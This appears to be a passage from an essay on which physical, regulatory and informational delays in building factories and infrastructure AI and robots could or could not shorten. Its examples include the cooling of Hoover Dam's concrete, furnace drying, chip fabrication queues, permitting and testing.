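Some steps take a certain time however many workers or robots are available. Cement, for example, gives off heat as it hardens. A thin wall soon loses the heat, but a very thick block can stay hot inside for decades, and it may crack as it cools and shrinks. The time a slab needs to lose most of its heat is roughly

t = L²/(π²κ)

where L is its thickness and κ measures how fast heat spreads, which for concrete is about one millionth of a square metre per second. A two-metre foundation that can cool from both sides takes about five days. Hoover Dam, on the Colorado River, is about 200 metres thick at its base, so the formula gives nearly 130 years. Engineers at the US Bureau of Reclamation, which was responsible for the dam, estimated 125.

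They got around this by shortening the distance the heat had to travel. Crews poured the dam in separate blocks, about five feet at a time, and laid more than 580 miles of thin steel pipe in the concrete. They pumped river water through the pipes, then refrigerated water. With less than a metre for heat to travel to a pipe, a block could cool in weeks. By 1935, about two years after the first pour, the whole dam had cooled, and crews filled the gaps between the blocks with grout.

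Concrete also needs time to gain strength. Engineers usually specify the strength it must have at 28 days, and an ordinary mix reaches about two-thirds of that in a week. Steam and fast-setting cement speed this up, and factories that cast concrete parts can often take them out of the mould the next morning. If the builder orders the parts early enough, they harden while crews are still digging.

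Water causes a similar problem in new furnace linings. Crews often line a furnace with heat-resistant concrete, which contains a few per cent of water. If they heat it too fast, the water turns to steam before it can escape. At 200°C, trapped steam reaches about 15 times atmospheric pressure and can burst the lining. Crews therefore hold the temperature a little above 100°C until the loose water has gone, then raise it in steps. Heating a large smelter this way takes one to two weeks.

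Manufacturers can shorten the wait by mixing in fine plastic fibres, which melt at around 165°C and leave channels for the steam to escape. They can also make blocks and dry them before delivery. The finished furnace still has to warm up slowly, because its parts expand at different rates. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, a two-week wait is equivalent to adding about 3% to the cost of the plant.

Advanced chips spend around three months in the factory and go through more than a thousand steps. For part of that time, they wait for a free machine. A chipmaker can move an urgent batch to the front of every queue, but this delays the other batches. To speed up every batch, it would need more machines for the same output, and those machines would sit idle more often.

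The minimum time a project takes depends on the method. Hoover Dam's builders cut the concrete's cooling time from more than a century to about two years, but they had to pay for cooling pipes and a refrigeration plant. Robots alone wouldn't have made the concrete cool any faster, though an AI engineer might have thought of the pipes.

### Scarce parts, permits and missing facts

Better planning can reduce the need for scarce parts. An AI planner could order transformers earlier, check thousands of suppliers, or switch to a part that is quicker to make, as Caltrans did on the MacArthur Maze. But if every owner has an equally good planner, the queue for transformers is as long as before.

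Permits and inspections are partly a planning problem too. *Rapid Construction Techniques* estimates that if robots built each house in a day, a city would have about 200 times fewer sites under construction at any moment. The city could then assign an inspector to each crew, or have a small team watch video from the robots. Builders with idle robots would also put more pressure on officials to decide quickly. But inspectors would still have as many houses to check each year, so they would save only travel and waiting time unless AI did some of the checking.

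Getting a new building method approved can take much longer than getting a single building approved. Potter notes that the United States has around 20,000 local permitting authorities, and that model building codes usually change only every three to five years. Rules allowing tall timber buildings took more than a decade to enter the model code, and states then had to adopt them. An AI system might need only an afternoon to invent a faster way to build, but getting permission to use it could take years. A government that wanted rapid growth could exempt robot factories from many of these rules, though people living nearby might lose some protection.

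Projects depend on some facts that nobody knows until someone measures them. Engineers can simulate how gas flows through a pipe because both have already been measured, but they can't know what an ore contains until someone samples it. Errors in such data are behind many of Merrow's failed megaprojects. A faster computer doesn't correct a bad sample, though an AI system might notice that the samples disagree and ask for more. Similarly, the wait during start-up is partly physical, but engineers also need time to find out what they got wrong.

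### The case that AI removes most of the premium

Most of the known costs of speed come from human workers and how people organise them. The whole 14% premium in Zarenski's overtime example is labour cost. Robots would get no overtime pay. Even if they lost as much output per hour as people do, working 20% more hours at about 8% of a human wage would add less than 1% to the cost of the building.

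Better planning could remove more of the costs of speed than robots would. Shortages of materials and tools seem to cause much of the output lost on overtime schedules, and DuPont shortened its shutdowns mainly by analysing the work better. If Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida's estimates for oil and gas projects are right, many builders could save both time and money by planning better.

Very good planning is rare today because skilled people are expensive. No ordinary buyer would pay for the months of preparation behind the three-hour house. An economy building 10,000 identical factories could plan one in that much detail and use the plan for all of them. When one crew found a better way to do a job, AI systems could update every other site the same day, much faster than the wartime shipyards shared their methods.

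Cheap robots might also make planning easier. *Rapid Construction Techniques* argues that expensive labour has pushed builders of large projects towards prefabrication and specialised crews, which save labour but make changes harder. With plenty of robots, a builder could return to simple materials such as cement, steel bars and pipe, and do more of the work in sequence. If a wall turned out slightly crooked, the robots would cut the next piece to fit.

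### The case that much of the delay remains

When one stage gets faster, the others take up a larger share of the total time. The food factory takes 113 weeks from the disaster to full output: 4 to get organised, 87 for construction and 22 for start-up. If robots built it ten times faster, it would reach full output in about 35 weeks, which is only about three times faster overall. If the robots had to wait 45 weeks for a bioreactor, built the rest of the factory in the meantime, and then installed the bioreactor in one week, the total would be 72 weeks.

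AI might not reduce what owners spend on speed. If AI halved the cost of each day saved in Bajari and Lewis's model, road contractors would save about 160 days instead of 126, and their total spending on speed would rise by 27%. Drivers would benefit, but contractors would be closer to the shortest possible schedule.

A tight plan also needs very reliable deliveries. If a day's work depends on 100 deliveries and each has a 99% chance of arriving on time, the chance that they all do is only 37%. *Rapid Construction Techniques* suggests keeping enough materials on site for one and a half houses. Spare timber and screws are cheap, but spare bioreactors or transformers would be very expensive in an economy that is short of them.

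The history of construction gives another reason for doubt. Builders have had critical-path software since around 1960, and later got computer drawings and better tools. Yet according to Potter, building 100 square feet of American house took about 85 hours of labour in 1962, almost the same as today. Houses have become more complicated, so builders have probably improved more than these figures suggest. Identical factories would also avoid the variation between sites that Potter blames for much of the problem. Still, earlier tools that seemed likely to save a lot of labour did not, and AI planners will face some of the same obstacles.

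Testing may be the hardest thing to speed up. Suppose a fault in a shared design stops one plant in 20 during its first year. Engineers who ran ten trial plants for a year would have only a 40% chance of seeing it. Meanwhile, an economy that doubled every year would have built as many new plants as it had at the start. A simulation could find the fault sooner, but only if it included the cause. The Liberty ships' designers didn't know how brittle their steel became in cold water, so even a detailed simulation of the hull could have missed the danger. Engineers could have broken a few samples of cold steel in a laboratory in less than a day, but someone first had to suspect that the cold mattered.
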